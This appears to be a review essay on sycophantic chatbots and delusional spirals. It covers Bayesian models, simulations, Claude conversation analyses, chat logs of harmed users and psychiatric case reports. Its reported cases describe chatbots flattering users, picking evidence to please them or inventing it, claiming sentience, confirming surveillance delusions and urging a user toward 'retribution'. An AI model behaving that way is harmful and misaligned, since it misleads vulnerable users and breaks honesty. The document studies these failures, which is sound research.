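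Chatbots could offer similar help to people who have no therapist or would be ashamed to confide in a friend. Despite her worries, Osler accepts that AI companions may reduce loneliness and shame and give people room to explore who they are. Developers have also built systems to help people write their autobiographies through conversation, such as *StorySage* (2025).

There is controlled evidence that a chatbot can improve memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had a chatbot ask mock witnesses a systematic series of brief questions about what they had seen. This gave the witnesses practice at remembering and improved their recall when a person later interviewed them in depth. The participants were recalling a staged event, not their own past, but the result suggests that the harm in the robbery experiment came from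 the false details the chatbot introduced, such as a car.

An assistant helping with a life story could therefore ask for details before offering an interpretation, and also ask about events that do not fit the story. If Priya says that people always push her aside, it could ask when someone last took her side. It still could not tell her what she had left out, because it did not witness the events. A brother who was at the same Christmases could tell her about a quarrel she left out, though they may disagree about who started it.

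## How can a conversation drift from the facts even when the user reasons well?

A user can reason correctly from every reply and still become sure of something false if she is wrong about how the chatbot selects what to tell her. Similarly, a manager whose staff pass on only good news may reason faultlessly and still be misled, because he assumes that someone would have mentioned any bad news.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their user is an ideal Bayesian, who changes her confidence in response to evidence exactly as probability theory requires. She has no favourite theory and no wish for flattery. They ask whether a sycophantic chatbot can still draw her into a delusional spiral, in which she grows more confident in a false belief over a long conversation.

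### One round of the conversation

The model concerns one fact with two possible answers, such as whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous. In the simulations it is safe, but the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, and she voices each view as often as she believes it. If she is 70% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so seven times in ten.
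2. The bot looks at two new pieces of evidence. Because the vaccine is safe, each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger. These chances would be the other way round for a dangerous vaccine.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial bot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make something up.
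4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues illustrate this with two headlines, one about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism and the other about a child who had a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If the user has just said she is worried, an impartial bot is equally likely to mention either. A sycophantic bot mentions the allergic reaction, or falsely claims that the study found a link.

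If she says in the next round that vaccines are safe, the sycophantic bot supports that instead, since it has no aim of turning her against them. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, and the remaining replies were impartial. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. A conversation counted as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% confident that the vaccine was dangerous.

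### Twelve replies to near certainty

Evidence of danger is 1.5 times as likely if the vaccine is dangerous as if it is safe (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each report of danger therefore multiplies the user's odds on "dangerous" by 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. If she has heard n more reports of danger than of safety:

odds on "dangerous" = 1.5ⁿ

Eleven extra reports raise her odds to about 86 to 1, or 98.9%. Twelve raise them to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%, which is over the threshold.

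An impartial bot reports danger only 40% of the time, so her odds usually fall. The chance that reports of danger ever get twelve ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends.

A truthful bot can do much worse than this if it chooses which facts to share. When the user voices the false view, the bot can find a true fact that supports it unless both pieces of evidence point to safety, which happens 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5). It can therefore support her 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial bot. With ten pieces of evidence to choose from, it could support her more than 99% of the time.

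The same bot also helps users who are right. When a user voices the true view, it gives her a supporting fact 84% of the time, compared with 60% for an impartial bot. For an undecided user the two effects cancel out, and 40% of replies report danger, the same share as from an impartial bot. But chance can tip her towards the false view. Once she is more than about 71% confident in it, more than half of a fully sycophantic bot's replies support it, although they are all true. Three extra reports of danger would take her to 77%.

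By these rules, about 15% of users talking to a truthful but fully sycophantic bot would eventually become 99% sure of the false view, though some would need more than 100 rounds.

### Lying bots, truthful bots and warned users

Chandra and colleagues tested two possible remedies, separately and together. They made the bot report only true facts, as a chatbot with reliable sources might, and they told the user about sycophancy.

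| Bot | User | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent evidence | Assumes that the bot is impartial | Rise from almost none with an impartial bot to half of all conversations with a fully sycophantic one |
| Reports only true facts | Assumes that the bot is impartial | Less common, but above the impartial level even when only 10% of replies are sycophantic |
| Can invent evidence | Knows the bot may be sycophantic | Much less common; above the impartial level when 10–50% of replies are sycophantic, then decline from 60% |
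| Reports only true facts | Knows the bot may be sycophantic | Less common than for the unsuspecting user, but above the impartial level from 20% and rising |

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invents evidence at random, to separate sycophancy from simple error. This bot also misled unsuspecting users, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every setting, because its errors did not follow users' opinions.

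The truthful bot's results show the risk of relying on citations alone, because links to genuine sources show that a fact is true but not what the chatbot left out.

More surprisingly, warned users remain vulnerable. The warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot selects its replies but not how often it does so, and she has to work that out during the conversation while also judging whether the vaccine is safe. If the bot agrees with her nearly every time, she soon notices and stops learning from it. If it is sycophantic only some of the time, its replies still contain useful information, so she keeps listening and chance can mislead her. Selected facts also look more like ordinary evidence than invented ones do. For warned users, the sycophantic bot that told only the truth was therefore more dangerous than the one that could lie.

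Chandra and colleagues compare this with a result in economics called Bayesian persuasion. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones, which is 60% of all defendants. The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor did, but she still convicts everyone implicated because half of them are guilty.

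However, the judge is wrong only as often as her standard of proof allows, and the same is true of the warned user. If the user starts out 50% sure and understands the bot correctly, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thought equally likely. Otherwise, her 99% confidence would be wrong too often. Chandra and colleagues reply that even this small risk matters at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". Actual users also have a much vaguer idea of how a chatbot works, so this limit does not protect them.

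### Confidence without information

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of bot, which gives users examples that would be typical if their stated hypothesis were true. The paper proves that, averaged over many such users, belief in each hypothesis does not change.

Suppose, using Chandra and colleagues' numbers, that a user is 60% sure the vaccine is dangerous. Batista and Griffiths' bot would give her evidence of danger 52% of the time, raising her to 69%, and evidence of safety 48% of the time, lowering her back to 50%. Her average belief is still 60%, but each user drifts towards certainty. Of many users who start at 60%, about 60% end up sure that the vaccine is dangerous and the rest end up sure that it is safe. They have all become more confident, and as a group they are no closer to the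 truth.

The users in both models make one mistake. They treat the replies as a fair sample of the evidence. Because this mistake is about the source, careful reasoning about the vaccine will not reveal it.

### What the model leaves out

In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user learns about the vaccine only from the bot, which makes spirals look more likely than they would be for someone with other sources. Suppose she has reached odds of 130 to 1 on "dangerous" and then asks a doctor who is right 95% of the time. If the doctor says the vaccine is safe, her odds fall to about 7 to 1, so she is still 87% sure it is dangerous. If a second, equally reliable doctor whose errors are independent of the first's agreed, she would be 26% sure. But if she had asked one doctor before opening the chatbot, she would have started the conversation only 5% sure it was dangerous, and mostly voiced the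 true view from then on.

These figures assume that she believes the doctors. A user may instead ask the chatbot to interpret the outside evidence, as the man with the distant friend did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots in real conversations sometimes dismissed such evidence.

Some friends and relatives would challenge the user, but others might share her suspicion or have heard the same thing from their own chatbots. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) models chatbots within a social network for this reason. The same mechanism can also occur between people. Chandra and colleagues mention yes-men who surround powerful people, and teenagers who keep confirming each other's gloomy thoughts.

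Their user cannot stop before round 100 either. Most people would not discuss a vaccine for that long, and a spiral needs at least twelve rounds, so this also makes spirals look more common. But if people leave when a chatbot disagrees with them and stay when it agrees, spiralling users will be overrepresented in the longest conversations.

The model may underestimate the risk because it leaves out motives. Someone who enjoys being right, or needs a chatbot's company, may give agreement more weight than it deserves. The model also lets the bot choose between only two facts each round, though a real chatbot can draw on an enormous body of text. On the other hand, the model never runs out of new evidence, whereas a careful user would eventually notice a real chatbot repeating itself.

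The realistic level of sycophancy is also uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50–70% by Fanous and colleagues as a rough guide. According to Batista and Griffiths, the Fanous study classified 58.2% of cases as sycophantic, but models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot selects evidence to please the user, and newer models may behave differently.

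The model therefore cannot show how common spirals are, but it does support the claim that they can happen without carelessness or wishful thinking. Chandra and colleagues go further and say we should not see delusional spiralling as a symptom of irrational thinking, but that doesn't follow for actual cases, where poor reasoning may still play a large part.

### When the chatbot's replies escalate too

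In Chandra and colleagues' model, the bot is just as sycophantic in the last round as in the first. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that a chatbot's replies can also become more extreme as the conversation goes on, through a process they call *bidirectional belief amplification*. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and she states it more strongly. Her stronger statement becomes part of the input for the next reply, which may then go further too.

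Dohnány and colleagues expect human biases to contribute. People give more weight to information that fits what they already believe and reason towards conclusions that comfort them. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who doubled her odds after each report, instead of multiplying them by 1.5, would need only seven extra reports to pass 99%.

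To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations about a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the worker, with varying degrees of paranoia, and another played the chatbot, with one of six personas ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message (coefficient 0.37), and the user's influence on the chatbot was slightly stronger (0.45).

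This simulation shows that two copies of a language model can make each other's messages more paranoid, at least when their instructions encourage it. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users reveal little about human thinking. The same model also wrote and rated the messages, so the ratings were not an independent check.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same feedback in chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. But the strongest influence over time was from a chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot message would endorse a delusion, while the user's influence on the chatbot raised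 those odds by about a quarter.

That is a problem for any explanation based only on agreement with the user. Once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, it may keep doing so to stay consistent with its earlier messages, even if the user has started to have doubts. Mehta and colleagues point out that their sample was small and unusual, and that one message predicting another does not prove causation.

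### Imitation and personal detail

Augustin and colleagues propose that sycophancy works together with two other chatbot features in an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have experienced one. These features are linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot copies the user's vocabulary and style, and hyperpersonalised generation, in which it builds new content from the user's ideas and history.

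When Priya told the assistant that people always push her aside, it could have repeated the phrase "pushed aside", which would be alignment. Connecting her manager with the teacher and employer who overlooked her would be personalisation. Neither requires the assistant to agree with her, but both could make its replies feel more perceptive than they are.

There is evidence that chatbots imitate their users. Augustin and colleagues cite a comparison in which 16 language models adapted to their partners' message length and use of small words such as "the" and "of". In 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved towards its style more gradually. But no one has shown that more imitation leads to more delusion, and the proposal doesn't explain why only a minority of users are affected.

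Their proposal does cover the formation of new beliefs, which Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out. In that model, the user can become surer that the vaccine is dangerous, but she can never arrive at a new belief, such as that her doctor is hiding the danger. Priya became more confident in her suspicion, and her suspicion also became more detailed. In a co-constructed belief, the added detail may matter more than the added confidence.

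### A tipping point and a way back

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, borrow methods from physics to describe how a belief changes over time. They measure belief by H, the logarithm of the odds on the delusional view, so zero means undecided. If the user has no initial bias towards either view, H changes at the rate:

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

The term aH represents the feedback, which pushes the user further in whichever direction she already leans. Its strength, a, is the product of the chatbot's tendency to echo her and her liking for flattery. The sinh term pulls her back towards doubt. Because sinh(H) is close to H when H is small but grows much faster when H is large, this pull is strongest when her belief is extreme.

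If a is less than 2r, the user always returns to being undecided. If a is greater than 2r, the slightest lean takes her to one of two settled beliefs. Suppose r is 0.5, so the threshold is 1. When a is 1.2, she settles at about 74% confidence in one view or the other, and when a is 2, she settles at about 90%. For her to settle at 99%, a would have to be nearly 11.

Outside evidence can change the mind of a user who has settled on the false view, but only if it is strong enough. With r at 0.5, the steady push needed is about eleven times as strong at a = 2 as at a = 1.2. An undecided user would need only a slight push, which agrees with the example of the doctors, where one opinion before the conversation helped more than one afterwards.

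Ghosh and colleagues model the warned user described by Chandra and colleagues as someone who barely likes flattery, which removes the echo effect. A truthful bot that selects sources to suit her can still mislead her if she gives those sources enough weight. The equations make these relationships precise, but they can't yet predict who will pass the threshold because nobody has measured a or r in real people.

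### From one user to a whole population

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how a whole population could drift from the facts without any flattery. Developers train assistants partly on what users write and prefer, users learn from the assistants, and developers then train new versions on what those users write. The hypothesis is that this loop will eventually entrench false beliefs across the population.

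In this model, many users estimate an unknown quantity. Each keeps taking her own noisy measurements and tells an AI her current estimate. The AI combines the estimates and announces the result, which each user treats as independent information. But the result already includes her own earlier estimate, so she counts that estimate twice. She then reports her new, overconfident estimate to the AI, and the cycle repeats.

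Beliefs lock in when:

number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI > 1

A weight of 1 means treating someone's report as exactly as reliable as they claim. With 100 users, the threshold is crossed when both weights are above 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone converges on the truth. Above it, feedback increases confidence exponentially while new measurements increase it only at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight in a larger group, so having millions of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

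Their theorem shows only that the population will not settle on exactly the right value, not how far off it will be. If the early measurements were good, the locked-in estimate could be nearly right. The greater danger is that the users could no longer correct it.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 language-model agents repeatedly consulted an "authority" that got its opinions from them. On all four topics, the agents ended up with similar opinions near one extreme. But the topics were matters of opinion, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, so the simulation shows a loss of diversity rather than a move towards false beliefs.

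Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. It also turned downwards when new versions replaced old ones, on all three dates with enough data. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops happened.

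If double counting is the cause, tracking where information came from should help. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested this by training language models to give less weight to reports that only repeat earlier ones. In its simulation, each round added an AI's report and up to three repetitions of it by simulated people, but no new evidence. The training reduced measures of drift and error by 65% to 91%.

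### Where the accounts disagree

Most of these accounts predict that agreement makes false beliefs stronger, so finding this effect would not help much in choosing between them. Researchers would learn more by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Change | One prediction | A different prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Increase sycophancy in small steps | Chandra and colleagues: the risk starts to rise immediately | Ghosh and colleagues: undecided users stay undecided until the feedback passes a threshold |
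| Warn users about a chatbot that can invent evidence | Chandra and colleagues: moderate sycophancy still misleads some of them | Ghosh and colleagues: users who stop responding to flattery escape the echo effect at any level |
| Remove the chatbot's earlier replies from its input | Mehta and colleagues: its next reply is less likely to endorse the delusion | Chandra and colleagues: no change, if the user voices the same opinion |
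| Stop the imitation and personal detail but keep the agreement | Augustin and colleagues: the spiral weakens | Chandra and colleagues: no change |
| Give one assistant to many users with different opinions | Chandra and colleagues: users move apart, towards opposite certainties | Qiu and colleagues: users become more alike as the assistant learns from them |

Removing the earlier replies is the easiest test, because researchers can rerun saved conversations without exposing anyone to a delusion. They could test the predictions about sycophancy and warnings on volunteers, using harmless questions with known answers.

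The predictions about many users could both be right, because they concern different timescales. A sycophantic assistant might push two neighbours towards opposite views of a vaccine within a week, while training on everyone's conversations might make the whole street think more alike over several years. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are best placed to run randomised tests of this feedback, since they control the chatbots and can follow the same users over time.

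## What do records of real conversations show?

Records of real conversations show that assistants sometimes confirm false beliefs and that some users act on those beliefs. This happens in a small share of conversations, but assistants have so many users that the total can still be large. The records provide much less evidence about whether the assistant caused the belief.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, examined 1,499,397 conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

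### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting jobs above wildlife, against her own values. It might also draft a public comment that misstates her view, which she sends because she is short of time.

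This definition excludes much ordinary dependence, since neither deferring to someone nor losing a skill counts in itself. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. They use the same example as Appiah, navigation by the stars.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person values or what she did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment:

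- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user hands moral judgements to the assistant.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values.

They also looked for signs that the potential had been *actualised*, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent. They rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and personal vulnerability. Each scale had four levels.

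| Level | Reality distortion potential | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | The user has other resources and functions normally without the assistant |
| Mild | It flatters the user or lets a minor error pass | The user checks it habitually or feels uncomfortable without it |
| Moderate | It validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The user has difficulty functioning without it and is distressed when it is unavailable |
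| Severe | It confirms delusional beliefs or makes up information | The user cannot function without it |

The reliance scale does not measure how much people depend on an assistant to check their beliefs. The man who suspected that his friend was drifting away might score "none" if he slept well and went to work as usual, even though he could not name anything that would count against his suspicion. Someone who asks an assistant whether to shower or eat first may be severely reliant without holding any false belief.

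### How far to trust the ratings

To protect users' privacy, no person read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these and summarised what the user and the assistant had done. Software then grouped similar summaries.

To test the ratings, a human labeller scored 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same level in 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is lenient because the scales have only four levels, and "moderate" counts as a match for "severe". In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the smaller model had discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

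Even a small error rate can greatly distort the count of something rare. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe reality distortion potential, which is 0.076% of all conversations and 1% of those it rated. If it had wrongly rated 1% of the conversations it assessed as severe, those errors alone could account for the whole figure. A test on 50 conversations cannot rule this out. Opus may also have missed cases, and Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

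Another limit, which better software would not remove, is that Opus could judge whether a belief was plausible but often not whether it was true. It can compare a claim about vaccines with the scientific consensus. But its instructions also give the example of a severe case in which a user thinks her husband is poisoning her, and the assistant agrees and urges her to leave. Opus can tell that the assistant had no evidence, but not what the husband did. The scale therefore measures how recklessly an assistant confirmed a belief, and some of the beliefs may have been correct.

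### How often it happened

Severe potential for reality distortion occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%). Severe potential for distorted values and for distorted actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

Opus found signs that a user had adopted a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. The researchers looked for actual effects in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so this figure does not mean that most severe conversations led to a false belief. They found actualised action distortion in 0.018% of conversations and no actualised value distortion. They think these figures are probably too low, because people who come to regret a conversation may never return to say so. However, they had only a handful of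 known cases to test this part of the method on.

The potential for distortion varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion. The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. The 8% is so much higher than 0.076% partly because it includes moderate ratings and all three kinds. Even so, the average for all conversations is a poor guide to the risk for someone who mostly asks about her marriage.

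### Agreement more often than invention

In conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism. The second most common was false precision, where the assistant gave exact answers to questions nobody could answer, such as the percentage chance of a romantic outcome. Outright fabrication was rare.

The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. In one group of conversations, users described glances, emoji and the timing of texts, and Claude treated these as proof of love. In another, users suspected surveillance, and Claude accepted technical glitches and coincidences as evidence, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most conversations of this kind escalated as users built larger claims on each reply. Conversations in which users asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages usually didn't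 escalate, but the users kept returning with similar requests.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users rarely tested the beliefs against reality. But they had instructed Opus to give higher ratings when users did not push back and when validation was frequent. Conversations in which users challenged the assistant were therefore more likely to get low ratings and be left out of the analysis, which accounts for part of this pattern. The finding that validation was more common than fabrication is more reliable, because fabrication could also lead to a severe rating.

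Some users who adopted false beliefs went on to end relationships, send confrontational messages or prepare public announcements. Most of them expressed continued belief, not regret. In a different group, people who had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude drafted often expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A plausible reason for the difference is that a badly judged message soon gets a reply from someone outside the conversation, while a belief about secret surveillance may never be tested that way.

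### Users' approval and the rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than unrated ones. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief were also rated above average, but those with actualised action distortion were rated well below average.

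As with OpenAI's April 2025 update, users' approval was a poor check on the assistant's behavior. But the ratings do not show that people prefer to be misled, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful assistant.

The researchers also tested a preference model, also called a reward model. They wrote 360 prompts likely to produce disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and looked at which ones the model preferred. Choosing the replies it preferred had little effect on the share that were disempowering. The model did not reward such replies as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably discourage them either.

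Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year in conversations that users rated, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase built up over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer basic failures to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

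### Nineteen people who reported harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore and colleagues could follow beliefs that developed over months, which a study of single conversations cannot do, because 19 users, or in some cases their families, gave them long chat histories. These contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,600 messages per person. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a minority of very long conversations contained a large share of the messages.

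The team read through the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing a delusional belief or claiming to be sentient. Google's Gemini 3 Flash model then applied the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Agreement varied widely between codes and was barely better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

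Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o.

Moore and colleagues classified more than 70% of chatbot messages as sycophantic, but their category is broad. It includes summarising what the user has just said, which the chatbots did in 36.3% of messages and which good therapists also do.

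The logs also show that a chatbot can accept a user's premise while appearing to give advice. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and said he wanted to kill people there. The chatbot treated the girlfriend as someone who could be killed, and suggested that he try to bring her back first and seek retribution afterwards.

Expressions of affection and claims of sentience often appeared together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after romantic messages. Perhaps affection kept people talking, or people who were already attached both talked longer and expressed more affection.

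None of these percentages apply to chatbot users in general. Participants volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them. Many came from a support group, and journalists referred others. The researchers then left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Similarly, someone who studied only car crashes might find that 40% happened on wet roads, but to know how dangerous wet roads are, they would also have to count the drivers who got home safely.

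The study doesn't include a comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. If 37.5% of chatbot messages to those people also contained claims of grand significance, the figure would tell us little about what makes a conversation dangerous. Moore and colleagues accept this, and say that their codes describe what happened to these participants and cannot distinguish delusional conversations from others.

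### A frame that many users shared

All 19 participants had discussed awakening, consciousness, superintelligence or similar themes with a chatbot. Adele Lopez described a wider pattern of such conversations in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong. She collected online posts by people whose chatbots had taken on a supposedly awakened personality and talked about spirals, recursion and a shared mission. She called this quasi-religious outlook "spiralism".

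Sharma and colleagues found a similar group among Claude's users. These people saw themselves as uniquely able to awaken an AI and took titles such as "Keeper" and "Memory Guardian". Claude often confirmed their special role.

Many strangers arrived at the same vocabulary, which suggests that the assistants contributed some of the content of these beliefs, perhaps from the science fiction and mysticism in their training text. But users also copied prompts and ideas from one another online, which may explain some of the repetition. Because Lopez searched for cases that fitted the pattern, her collection shows that the same ideas can recur across many conversations, but not how many users have encountered them.

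### Patients and case reports

Another approach is to search hospital records for people who became ill. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis they linked to chatbot use.

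Of these 28, 61% were having their first psychotic episode. In a comparison group of 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using generative AI, 29% were. The difference suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. Estimating the risk for such patients would require knowing how many first-episode patients the hospital had treated.

Bergson and colleagues also judged what part the chatbot had played. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the study, gives the counts:

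| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: it strengthened ideas that were already distorted | 18 |
| Object: the delusion was about the chatbot | 6 |
| Catalyst: it set off new symptoms | 3 |
| Co-author: it helped to build the harmful story | 1 |

The rating system behind these judgements has not been clinically validated, and all the patients came from one hospital. Doctors may also have missed cases, since chatbots appear in a patient's notes only if somebody brings them up.

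Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with that model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence for that connection, since more than half of the study period fell after the release, chatbot use was growing throughout, and the clinicians began their search because they were already seeing more such patients.

In the case report *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Joseph Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed that the chatbot had encouraged the belief, but she had also been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. She relapsed three months later, after stopping the antipsychotics, restarting the stimulants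 and continuing to use chatbots intensively. Because these factors overlapped, nobody can say which mattered most.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) reports a different sequence. After consulting ChatGPT, a 60-year-old man replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. ChatGPT may have given him an ordinary false belief, that bromide was a suitable substitute for salt, and the bromide then caused the psychosis. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not check what ChatGPT had told him.

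### Rates that count different things

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that would be roughly 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to these signs, because some people in any group of that size would be psychotic or manic even if chatbots did not exist.

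| What researchers counted | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential (Sharma and colleagues) | All sampled Claude conversations | 0.076% |
| Actualised reality distortion (Sharma and colleagues) | All sampled Claude conversations | 0.048% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind (Sharma and colleagues) | Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
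| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | People using ChatGPT in a given week | 0.07% |
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use (Bergson and colleagues) | Mental health patients at one hospital over about 40 months | 0.013% |
| Delusional thinking (Moore and colleagues) | Users' messages in 19 logs chosen because of harm | 15.5% |

The 0.076% figure counts conversations and the 0.07% figure counts people, so they don't confirm each other, even though they are close. Suppose everyone has 20 conversations a week and 0.076% of all conversations are severe. If the severe conversations are spread at random, about 1.5% of users will have at least one in a given week. If they all belong to people whose every conversation is severe, only 0.076% will. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell which case is closer to the truth.

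### Starting, strengthening or attracting

Chatbots might be linked to false beliefs because they start the beliefs, strengthen them, or attract people who already hold them.

Attraction certainly plays some part. People with psychosis have long built new technology into their delusions, and Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of an imaginary "influencing machine" with invisible wires. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using it fit this pattern. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, so some presumably open a chatbot because they are already ill.

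There is better evidence that chatbots strengthen beliefs than that they start them. Amplification was the chatbots' most common role at Vanderbilt, and validation was the most common mechanism in the Claude conversations. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. Users tended to cause the sudden increases in delusional content, while chatbots kept the delusions going for longer.

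Even so, a user who has stopped sleeping and is getting more ill may write more delusional messages whatever the chatbot says, and its replies may simply reflect what she writes. Mehta and colleagues also measured what people wrote, which may differ from how firmly they believed it.

There is less evidence that chatbots start false beliefs. It consists of the three Vanderbilt patients for whom the chatbot was a catalyst, cases like the woman whose brother had died, and the shared vocabulary of spiralism. The claim is much easier to accept for everyday false beliefs, since anyone can get a wrong fact from a chatbot, as the man who took bromide may have done.

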